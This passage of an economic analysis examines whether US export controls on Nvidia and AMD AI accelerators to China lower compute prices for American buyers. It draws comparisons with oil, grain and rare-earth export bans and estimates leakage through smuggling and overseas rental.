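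An effective ban should have widened the cross-border price gap by making maize cheaper in the exporting country. Porteous found no statistically significant effect, and the gaps matched those in a simulation in which the governments never enforced the bans. The most likely explanation is that traders kept moving maize across the borders, which would mean leakage of close to 100 percent in the price formula. The result could also arise if some pairs of markets had little trade to stop.

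A price gap alone doesn't show whether the home price fell or the price abroad rose. American oil exports were too small to shift the world price much, so the discount on WTI mostly reflected cheaper oil at home. But when exporters supply a large part of the world market, their restrictions can open a gap by raising the price abroad while the home price barely changes.

Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, studied this problem for rice and wheat. When world prices rise, exporting countries restrict sales and importing countries cut tariffs to shield their own consumers. Export restrictions reduce supply on the world market and tariff cuts increase demand, so the world price rises further. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium to get a better view, which doesn't help if everyone does it. They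 attribute 45 percent of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices, to these policies.

If every country tries to hold down its domestic price, no country's consumers gain. Suppose a bad harvest would raise the price of rice from $100 to $150 a tonne everywhere, and each government tries to keep its domestic price at two thirds of the world price. Supply is the same, so domestic prices must still reach $150 for consumption to fall enough to match it, and the world price rises to $225. In practice countries insulate themselves to different degrees, so some gain and others lose. Anderson, Ivanic and Martin, in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation and Poverty*, found that in 2008 domestic prices rose less in some developing countries than they would have without these measures, but more in many other countries.

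Domestic buyers who gain from their own country's export controls can lose if another country retaliates. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The semiconductor industry uses all three, but raw materials like these make up only a small part of an accelerator's cost. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

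### Rare earths and nickel

China's quotas on rare earths come closer to the chip controls in that a single country dominated supply. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and catalysts, and around 2010 China mined more than 90 percent of the world's output. It limited exports with quotas and taxes, and in 2010 it cut the quota by about 40 percent. Prices outside China rose sharply, and by mid-2011 foreign buyers were paying several times the Chinese price for some of the metals.

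Chinese manufacturers therefore had a cost advantage over foreign competitors, and some foreign companies moved production to China to share it. Prices inside China stayed below what foreigners paid, but they also rose steeply in 2011, as speculators bought up stocks and the government closed illegal mines.

The gap did not last. Foreign customers used less, found substitutes or bought smuggled material, and prices collapsed after the summer of 2011. Exporters soon failed to fill their quotas. High prices had also drawn investment to mines outside China. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, and Lynas developed one in Australia. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell, but Lynas survived with Japanese financing, and China's share of world mining declined over the following decade.

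The United States, the European Union and Japan had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas. China defended the quotas as conservation, but a WTO panel ruled against it in 2014, finding that they served industrial policy. China abolished them at the start of 2015. A similar ruling against the chip controls, which China challenged at the WTO in December 2022, would probably have less effect, because the United States maintains that the WTO has no authority to judge its national security measures.

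Indonesia has gone further with nickel, which goes into stainless steel and batteries. It banned exports of raw ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. It wanted companies to process the ore in Indonesia. Smelters multiplied, and the country now mines more than half of the world's nickel. The policy lets smelters buy local ore for less than it would fetch abroad, but Chinese companies own many of them, so part of the benefit goes to foreign shareholders.

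### How far chips resemble oil, grain and metals

Crude oil is easy to redirect because it is nearly the same product whoever buys it. Even so, Gulf Coast refineries demanded a discount on shale oil because of a modest difference in density. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, differs much more from the chips American labs want. A lab that can buy a B300 has little use for an H20, so stopping H20 sales helps American labs only if Nvidia and its suppliers use the same production capacity for better chips.

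Oil and maize also come from many competing producers, not one dominant seller. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant found that in Texas, output from existing wells hardly responds to price, while drilling of new wells responds strongly. Chips that Nvidia has already ordered from TSMC are somewhat like oil from existing wells, and Nvidia will want to sell them to someone. But a dominant seller can cut later orders instead of lowering its home price, so the 4 to 8 percent that GAO measured for crude is a poor forecast for accelerators. Rare earths are a closer match, because Beijing controlled both how much China mined and how much it exported. The gap between Chinese and foreign rare earth prices was large, but Chinese buyers did not get lower prices than before.

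An export ban on chips should help buyers at home more than a similar ban on oil would. Producers can leave oil in the ground until a ban ends, but an accelerator loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones arrive, so Nvidia has a strong reason to find another buyer quickly. The effect is also harder to measure for chips. Economists could compare WTI with Brent, a nearly identical oil with an open world price, and the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, published what producers received in each state. Nobody publishes what Microsoft or Amazon pays Nvidia. Some rental rates and resale prices are public, but the largest contracts are private.

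The findings about enforcement and bottlenecks depend less on these differences. Porteous's result for maize came from bans that traders could evade, and chip controls may also be evaded because accelerators are small, valuable and easy to rent out over a network. Agerton and Upton's result is a reason not to attribute every price change near a policy date to the policy. That mistake is at least as easy to make with chips, because a new product generation or a memory shortage can arrive in the same quarter. The pass-through estimates also seem to apply to chips in direction, though not in size. Gasoline from two refineries is interchangeable, but a lab that has built its software around one cloud company cannot switch as easily. Cloud companies may therefore pass on less of a saving they all share than the 95 percent in the refinery data.

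Nvidia's export losses could also last longer than those of China's rare-earth miners. When China ended its quotas, manufacturers could go back to Chinese rare earths at once because the metal was the same. A Chinese AI company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has a reason to stay with them even if Washington lifts the controls.

The oil ban closed almost every foreign market except Canada, so American refineries were practically the only customers left for shale oil that could not leave the country. The chip controls close mainly China and a handful of smaller countries. Cloud companies and governments in Europe, the Gulf and most of Asia can still bid for the accelerators that China does not get, some of them under licence, so American buyers have to share any discount the controls create with them.

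## Whether chips barred from export go to domestic buyers

An export ban helps domestic buyers most when chip factories are full, as they are in late 2026. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia said customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. It had secured only enough supply for about 70 percent growth, and it expected supply to limit sales at least until the end of that fiscal year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company raised the growth figure to about 75 percent in November.

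During a shortage, other buyers want the manufacturing capacity freed when an export sale falls through. Whether that capacity can make the chips they want depends on how far along the export chips are in production at that point.

### From wafer to powered data centre

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which TSMC prints several dozen processor dies. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and H20) and its Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) use closely related versions of one TSMC process, so Nvidia can switch a wafer from one to the other until TSMC starts work on it. Printing takes about three months. A printed Hopper die can still become an H200 instead of an H20, because Nvidia makes the weaker H20 by disabling parts of the same design, but it cannot become a B300.

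Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, uses TSMC's next process, so production capacity freed on the older lines helps Rubin buyers only after TSMC moves equipment to the new process. Nvidia expected Rubin to bring in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and more after that. Capacity freed from Hopper chips is therefore becoming less useful to the customers at the front of the queue.

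TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them. The B300 joins two dies into one chip and needs a newer version of this packaging than the H200. TSMC has been refitting its older packaging lines, which takes months.

Memory is easier to redirect. The H200 and the B300 use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory, stacked eight layers high in the H200 and twelve in the B300. Memory chips ordered for one can go into the other if the manufacturer has not yet stacked them. Rubin needs a newer generation of memory too.

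Server assembly is less flexible but the easiest step to expand. H200s usually sit eight to a server, while Nvidia sells much of its newer output in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, which need different assembly lines. A finished server can go to another buyer unchanged, so one held back from export could run in the US. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst who says at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia amid the November 2026 rules.

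Domestic buyers of chips barred from export would still need a building with power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August that customers often have to secure land, electricity and a building shell two or three years ahead. An export ban doesn't increase the US supply of any of these, so an American company that gets extra chips at short notice must have a site ready or store the chips. Older chips are easier to house because an H200 draws about half as much power as a B300 and works in an air-cooled room.

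It is hard to say which of these steps limits output in late 2026. When an analyst asked Huang to rank them, he said only that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Prices suggest that the limit is memory. Nvidia said that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending in January 2027, and it has raised its own prices from the following quarter. A customer as large as Nvidia would probably not accept such increases if it could get enough memory without them. But a wafer shortage might not affect prices as much, because TSMC changes its prices slowly and tends to allocate capacity instead.

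If high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, barring a chip from export helps domestic buyers only in proportion to how much of that memory the chip contains. The largest Chinese order of 2026 was for cards that contain none. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia's RTX Pro cards have ordinary graphics memory and don't need advanced packaging. Banning their export would free many TSMC wafers but no high-bandwidth memory, except to the extent that memory companies could shift production to it.

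### The dispute over the H20

In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wanted the government to block these orders, mainly on security grounds. It also argued that every production slot they used could instead make H100s, B200s or other advanced chips for buyers in the United States and allied countries. Its evidence was that Nvidia could sell everything it made. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that manufacturing capacity was the constraint, and Larry Ellison of Oracle had described a dinner with Huang and Elon Musk as "begging for GPUs". The four largest cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $230 billion the year before.

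Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that users in the United States cannot have.

Nvidia dismissed a bill to put American buyers first as an answer to a problem that does not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*. The article also reports Nvidia's claim that H20 sales did not reduce the supply of H100s, H200s or Blackwell chips. Nvidia also said in September 2025 that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay.

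Nvidia's statement is believable for the H100 and H200. Most large customers had moved to Blackwell by then, and the whole Hopper family brought in only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call. The statement is harder to accept for Blackwell, because the same summary lists memory and chip manufacturing among the limits on Nvidia's sales. If both were scarce, an H20 that used newly ordered wafers and memory must have displaced something else. The statement can be true only of H20s made from stock, or from capacity that Nvidia could not have used for Blackwell in time.

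The April 2025 licence requirement provides a rough test because it stopped H20 sales overnight. Nvidia had warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could not sell and parts it had already agreed to buy. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, which it said was lower because it could reuse some of the materials. So less than a fifth of the stranded value went into other products. Nvidia also sold some finished H20s outside China, and Fortune (2025) reports a $180 million benefit from those sales. Nvidia's accounts show that the sales totalled about $650 million, roughly 4 percent of the value of the orders that IFP had wanted to block.

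In the short run, hardly any of the blocked H20s reached American buyers, and few of those buyers would have wanted them. Nvidia probably moved the production slots it had not yet used to Blackwell, which earned it more per die, but it has published no figures on this. H20 sales had fallen to about $50 million by the quarter to October 2025, yet VectorShift's summary still describes the cloud companies as sold out. That doesn't refute IFP, since the shortage might have been worse if Nvidia had still been making the H20.

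IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) is more cautious than its earlier paper. It models two cases, one in which chipmakers can expand output to serve China and one in which every Chinese purchase comes out of someone else's supply. If exports are banned and 4 percent of American chips are smuggled to China, the United States would gain 11.7 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 in the first case and 11.2 times as much in the second. Whether the barred chips go to American buyers hardly matters for the security argument, but it matters a great deal for what American labs pay for compute.

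### What happened to the H200

Analysts disagreed about how President Trump's December 2025 approval of H200 sales to China would affect other customers. In Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China* (2025), Charlie Dai of Forrester expected little disruption because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese chips. Manish Rawat of TechInsights thought renewed Chinese orders could lengthen waiting times for the H200 to between six and nine months, given the shortage of memory and packaging.

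Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to congressional committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that China's own approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

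Nvidia had already used wafers, packaging and memory to make the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. Using those inputs for domestic products instead would have brought a substantial gain. According to IFP, a B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, while an H200 has one die and six shorter stacks.

| | One H200 | One B300 | 600,000 H200s correspond to |
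|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 300,000 B300s |
| Layers of memory | 6 × 8 = 48 | 8 × 12 = 96 | 300,000 B300s |
| Computing performance (TPP) | 15,800 | 55,900 | 170,000 B300s |

Whether dies or memory are the limit, the inputs for 600,000 H200s would make about 300,000 Blackwell chips for other buyers. Those chips would have about 1.8 times the total computing performance of the H200s China lost, because Blackwell performs better per die. This gain is specific to the H200. Nvidia's proposed B30A, a version of the B300 for China with one die and four memory stacks, would have had half the performance of a B300 for half the inputs, so banning it would have moved computing performance from one market to the other without increasing the total.

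IFP assumes that American buyers take three quarters of the chips not sold to China and allied countries take the rest, so 225,000 of those 300,000 chips would have gone to the United States. For comparison, Amazon alone has agreed to install 2 million Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, or an average of 250,000 a quarter. Buyers would probably have had enough power to run the chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, 300,000 B300s need 0.6 gigawatts, and Nvidia expects neoclouds alone to add about 5 gigawatts in 2026.

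IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, so the 300,000 are 4.4 percent of that output. If factories are running at full capacity and demand for chips has the same elasticity that economists have measured for rented cloud machines, 0.5 to 0.94, then 4.4 percent more chips would lower the market-clearing price by about 5 to 9 percent. Output has probably grown more than IFP expected, which would make the effect smaller.

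This gain is hypothetical, because nobody can turn a finished H200 into half a B300. Nvidia can only sell it as an H200 to someone else, if it still owns it, and sales figures suggest that it may still own many of them. Its H200 sales to Chinese customers were less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, for a total of at most $3.3 billion. The reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have brought in $7.4 billion even at the price of the H20s in the 2025 orders, about $12,300 each. Most of them were therefore probably unsold in October, or held by middlemen outside China, unless the two anonymous people who gave Reuters the 600,000 figure were wrong.

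Nvidia should be able to resell the 600,000 H200s. They have probably already entered the United States, because the US government collects its 25 percent fee as a tariff on H200s that enter the country on their way to China. A neocloud with spare air-cooled space could use them. If Nvidia sold all of them outside China, they would add computing performance equal to about 2.5 percent of IFP's estimate of 2026 output. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked about the stock, so its plans are unknown.

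The November halt may do more to free production slots for other chips than to release the existing stock. Nvidia raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 at about the same time, and its forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. It had made the same assumption in August, so it was already planning most of its production without China. Nvidia also told investors that its H200 sales to China earned a lower margin than its average, so when capacity is scarce it gains by using the slots for Blackwell or Rubin chips. It is less clear why Nvidia built so large a stock, though it may have expected Beijing to give way.

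Domestic buyers benefit more from an export ban that is expected than from a sudden one. Nvidia has never had permission to sell its full-strength Blackwell accelerators in China, so it has planned their production for other customers from the start and has had no unsold stock meant for China to redirect or convert. Most of the diversion to domestic buyers probably happened through this kind of advance planning, which nobody can observe directly.

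The size of the price effect depends on how much China would buy without the controls. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its latest forecast, so China would be taking 12 percent of supply. If factories are running at full capacity, the price formula then implies that the controls lower American prices by 13 to 23 percent. The H200 accounted for 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its best quarter, which implies a much smaller reduction of 2 to 4 percent.

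The higher estimate comes from a man who was trying to persuade Washington to open the market, and it assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy freely. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would buy far more than their government allows. But American controls can't free up chips for US buyers by blocking sales that Beijing would block anyway, so the lower estimate is probably closer for the H200. It is hard to guess which is closer for full-strength Blackwell chips, because Beijing has never had to decide whether to let in large numbers of them.

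### Lost sales and later supply

These estimates treat the number of chips that factories can make as fixed. Over several years, that number depends on investment, and companies may invest less if the government closes one of their markets.

Nvidia's losses from the H20 licence requirement were large by most standards. Besides the $4.5 billion charge, it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter when the requirement arrived, and it estimated that it would lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. But its total revenue rose from $46.7 billion in the quarter to July 2025 to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The increase in the last quarter alone was almost $20 billion, more than the charge and the lost sales combined.

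Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity in future, also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Nvidia reported that operating expenses, most of which go to research and development, were 57 percent higher than a year before. These figures show no sign that losing China has held back its investment.

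AMD is less able to absorb such losses because its AI business is a small fraction of the size of Nvidia's. It took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 when the licence requirement stopped sales of the MI308, a chip it had designed for China. A weaker AMD would matter to American labs because the threat of switching to a rival is one of the few limits on what Nvidia can charge.

Studies of other companies give a mixed answer. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. They lost about $130 billion in combined market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined. The paper found no evidence that trade moved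 to the US or friendly countries instead.

That last result is evidence against the idea that barred sales automatically become domestic ones. But the paper covers a broad set of suppliers, most of which presumably had no queue of other customers. Nvidia has one, so its experience should resemble theirs only if the queue disappears.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied about thirty semiconductor companies and found no clear sign that the controls had slowed innovation. The sample is small, and the study covers only a few years, which is often how long it takes to develop one chip. The AI boom may also have hidden a modest slowdown.

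Lost sales to China would reduce later chip output mainly by leading suppliers to build fewer factories. TSMC and the memory companies decide how many to build based on the orders they expect several years ahead. If Nvidia and AMD could sell freely to China, they would commit to buying more, and some of the extra capacity would exist by the end of the decade. For now, larger orders could not make suppliers build much faster, because they are already running "flat out", according to Huang. If Nvidia's forecast is right, the controls will mostly change who gets the chips until early 2028. After that, some of the chips China would have bought will not be made.

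Chinese manufacturers could take over the market in the meantime, but not quickly. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity. So Chinese companies would probably still buy American chips in 2028 if both governments let them.

The forecast could fail sooner. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI labs whose purchases it supports with its own money or guarantees. If those labs could not raise enough money to keep buying, factories would have spare capacity well before 2028. Nvidia would then cut its orders for wafers and memory, and barring sales to China would reduce the number of chips made instead of increasing domestic supply.

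## Smuggling, overseas rental and the price gap with China

If the controls kept Chinese companies from getting the 12 percent of Nvidia's output they would otherwise take, American buyers would pay 13 to 23 percent less while factories are running at full capacity. But many Chinese companies have still obtained accelerators by buying smuggled servers, buying chips through subsidiaries outside China, and renting chips in third countries. These accelerators come from the same factories that supply American labs, so each one reduces the discount.

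### How much American compute Chinese companies still get

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies had a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents available at about the start of 2026, or 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A companion article started from the compute needed to train and run China's models and reached nearly the same total.

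| Source of Chinese companies' compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million |

Only the rented and smuggled chips count as leakage, since the legal imports were mostly the H20 and other models made for China.

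Most of the smuggled chips arrived in 2024 and 2025. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran a simulation 200,000 times, picking each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate is uncertain, since a single criminal case raised it by 30 percent.

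Purchases by subsidiaries are the least documented. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports officials' worry that rule changes in May 2025 had let companies such as Alibaba buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. New guidance was meant to stop this. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many chips were involved. ChinaTalk's rental figure probably includes some of them already, since it covers clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding them to it would count those chips twice.

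Renting was the largest route, and the diffusion rule would have closed it, as TechSpot notes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Distance probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using rented overseas clusters for large training runs, because the heavy traffic stays inside the data centre and only the training data and the finished model have to travel. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, citing the delay in sending data over such distances, but Carnegie's account is more plausible.

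Most estimates put the compute that Chinese companies rent at about 1 million H100-equivalents. Kok and colleagues report that IFP projected, before the November rule, about 1 million at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is the most Chinese companies could rent, because it counts all compute on the worldwide commercial rental market except what the American frontier labs take. King thinks the true number is nearer the bottom of the range.

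The estimates differ more on what share of Chinese companies' compute this makes up. IFP puts it at 23 percent in 2026 and 32 percent in 2027. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues it was roughly 30 percent, and ChinaTalk's figures imply 37 percent. Much of the disagreement is about the total, which IFP puts at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

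About two thirds of the overseas rental is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would rise to 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. Both percentages cover data-centre capacity in general rather than accelerators, so they show how much the region's operators depend on Chinese customers but cannot be converted into a number of chips.

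### Why renting abroad kept Chinese demand in the same market

Suppose a Chinese company wants 1,000 B300s but export controls forbid Nvidia to ship them to China, so a Malaysian operator orders the same number and rents them to the Chinese company. Total orders for Nvidia's chips are the same as they would be without the controls, so an American cloud company waiting for its own B300s does not get them any sooner. The controls have changed where the chips are shipped and perhaps added the operator's margin to the Chinese company's bill.

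Chinese companies and US labs sometimes share a supplier. King calculates that American cloud companies hold about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI compute. One of the largest items in ChinaTalk's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with Oracle, which also supplies OpenAI.

Events after the November 2026 rule support this view. CNBC found an unusual number of Nvidia GPUs on offer, with thousands of B300s in need of new buyers, according to *#B300 新聞*, a news digest from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the trading platform GPU Mart linked the surge to the rule. Chips that Chinese customers had been about to use became available to other buyers. However, a trading platform has an interest in advertising plentiful stock, and thousands of chips is a small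 number in a market where orders run into the millions.

Chips in Malaysia are imperfect substitutes for chips in Texas, because an American lab may refuse to put its model weights abroad or may need tens of thousands of accelerators on one site. The two markets are connected mainly through new production, which Nvidia can ship to either place.

### The price of a B300 server

Dealers in China quote prices for smuggled servers with eight B300s. Benzinga, citing Reuters, gives US and Chinese prices for late 2025 and April 2026. The Financial Times also gave prices for both countries in June, according to 鉅亨網. Figures for November come from Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the Chinese commentator 美股投资客 (2026), in *东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍*, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Conversions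 use 7 yuan to the dollar unless the source gave its own.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | China ÷ US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | Benzinga |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | Benzinga |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 | 鉅亨網 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Not given | Not given | Downing |
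| 19 November 2026 | 23 million yuan ($3.3 million) | Not given | Not given | 美股投资客 |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000, implied | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

These are dealers' quotes for a banned product, and they don't fully agree. 美股投资客 puts the Chinese price at 7 million yuan already at the start of 2026. In April, Miller (2026) warned in *Nvidia AI server prices rise in China amid supply and export curbs* that figures such as $1 million varied between sources. The low American price in June is probably for a different configuration or a list price, not a real fall.

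The Chinese price rose by more than $2 million in a year, while the American price rose by roughly $70,000 to $180,000. Even allowing for large errors in these figures, the gap widened mostly because the Chinese price rose. The price gap is therefore no evidence that the controls made chips cheaper in the United States.

Several things pushed the Chinese price up. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026, and the supply of smuggled servers shrank. Demand also grew quickly. Benzinga cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI usage, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), rose from 5 to 32 percent in the year to March. By early November Nvidia was requiring cloud partners abroad to keep 51 percent of capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. Most of the price increase came before the government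 announced its rental rule on 16 November.

The price gap with China can grow this wide without much effect in America because the smuggled quantity is small. ChinaTalk's figure of 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is 2.3 percent of the world's stock. If all of those chips had been sold elsewhere, the market-clearing price outside China would be 2 to 5 percent lower, assuming elasticities of 0.5 to 0.94. Without them, Chinese buyers would be competing for very little supply.

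Rents in China have risen too, but they are much closer to American ones. 美股投资客 reports that the monthly rent for a B300 server rose from 120,000–150,000 yuan to 400,000 yuan, or nearly $10 an hour per chip. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which is based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, gives the American rate in late November as $7.19. The comparison is loose because the contracts may differ in length.

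A server that costs 23 million yuan and rents for 400,000 yuan a month takes almost five years to pay for itself, before electricity. Few buyers would accept that for hardware that becomes outdated so quickly, unless they expect rents to keep rising or need servers that no foreign government can switch off. 方 also reports that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers. The $3 million quotes may reflect only a few sales, and the rent is probably a better guide to what the compute is worth in China.

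### An estimate of leakage

Leakage, L, is the share of barred demand that is still met. ChinaTalk's central figures for rented and smuggled chips total 1.48 million H100-equivalents. It is harder to estimate how much Chinese companies would have wanted without the controls. Jensen Huang's figure for the Chinese market implies 12 percent of supply. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue, but American demand has since grown so much that this share would probably have fallen even without the controls.

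Barred demand is each assumed share of the world stock of 20 million, minus the 0.46 million legal imports. The table shows leaked chips as a fraction of barred demand. The last column applies the price formula to the barred demand that leaked chips don't meet, assuming factories are at full capacity.

| China's share without controls | Barred demand | L | Reduction in the American price |
|---|---|---|---|
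| 12% | 1.94 million | 76% | 2 to 5% |
| 20% | 3.54 million | 42% | 11 to 20% |
| 25% | 4.54 million | 33% | 16 to 28% |

The uncertainty in the leaked quantity matters as much as the choice of row. With a share of 20 percent, L is 22 percent if the rented and smuggled totals are both at the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges, and 89 percent if both are at the top. Huang's figure covers sales inside China, so it may leave out chips that Chinese companies would have used abroad anyway, for example to serve TikTok's foreign users, which would make 76 percent too high. But excluding the imports that Beijing would have blocked would raise L.

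A value between 40 and 75 percent seems reasonable for the period up to November 2026. The price of a B300 server in late 2025 suggests the upper end, since Chinese buyers were paying only about 14 percent more than Americans. At the same elasticities, a price difference of that size cuts purchases by 6 to 12 percent. But this applies only to companies willing to buy smuggled hardware, which Nvidia refuses to support.

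The November rule could reduce L substantially, because rental made up more than two thirds of the leak. Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent warned of delays to a future model, Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans, and bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant for ByteDance. IFP had expected Chinese companies to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2027, equal to about 510,000 B300s, or 7 percent of the output it forecast for 2026.

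*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, can be used to estimate the most that American buyers could gain from tighter controls. If Washington enforced the ban on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, installed compute in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. Chinese companies would lose compute equal to about 8 percent of the American stock. If all of it went to American buyers, the market-clearing price would be 8 to 15 percent lower.

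Rhodium thinks a muddled policy, somewhere between strict and loose, is more likely. In its looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the hyperscalers. Chinese demand would then return legally, through the same cloud companies that supply the American labs.

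## What compute prices did when the controls changed

So far, estimates of the controls' effect on American compute prices range from 2 to 28 percent. An effect of that size is hard to detect in rental rates, even though some are public and they move faster than Nvidia's prices. Two indexes of the same chip can differ by more than the estimated effect on the same day, and rates have doubled within weeks while the controls stayed the same.

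### How an index turns rentals into one price

In early December 2026, the hourly rental price of a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 across four published indexes, with the highest 35 percent above the lowest. No exchange handles all rentals, so each compiler gathers its own sample of deals or offers and averages them in its own way.

Some price trackers record what customers paid, and others record what sellers asked. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals at neoclouds put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ornn bases its index on transactions, according to *Backing Ornn* by Galaxy, an investor in the company. Ornn also sells futures contracts that pay out according to the index, so its customers lose money if the index is wrong.

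*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an index built from a broader mix of prices. The firm collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, reduces them to one price per provider, and gives hyperscalers more weight than the rest. For the H100, it also blends in its own surveys of contract prices.

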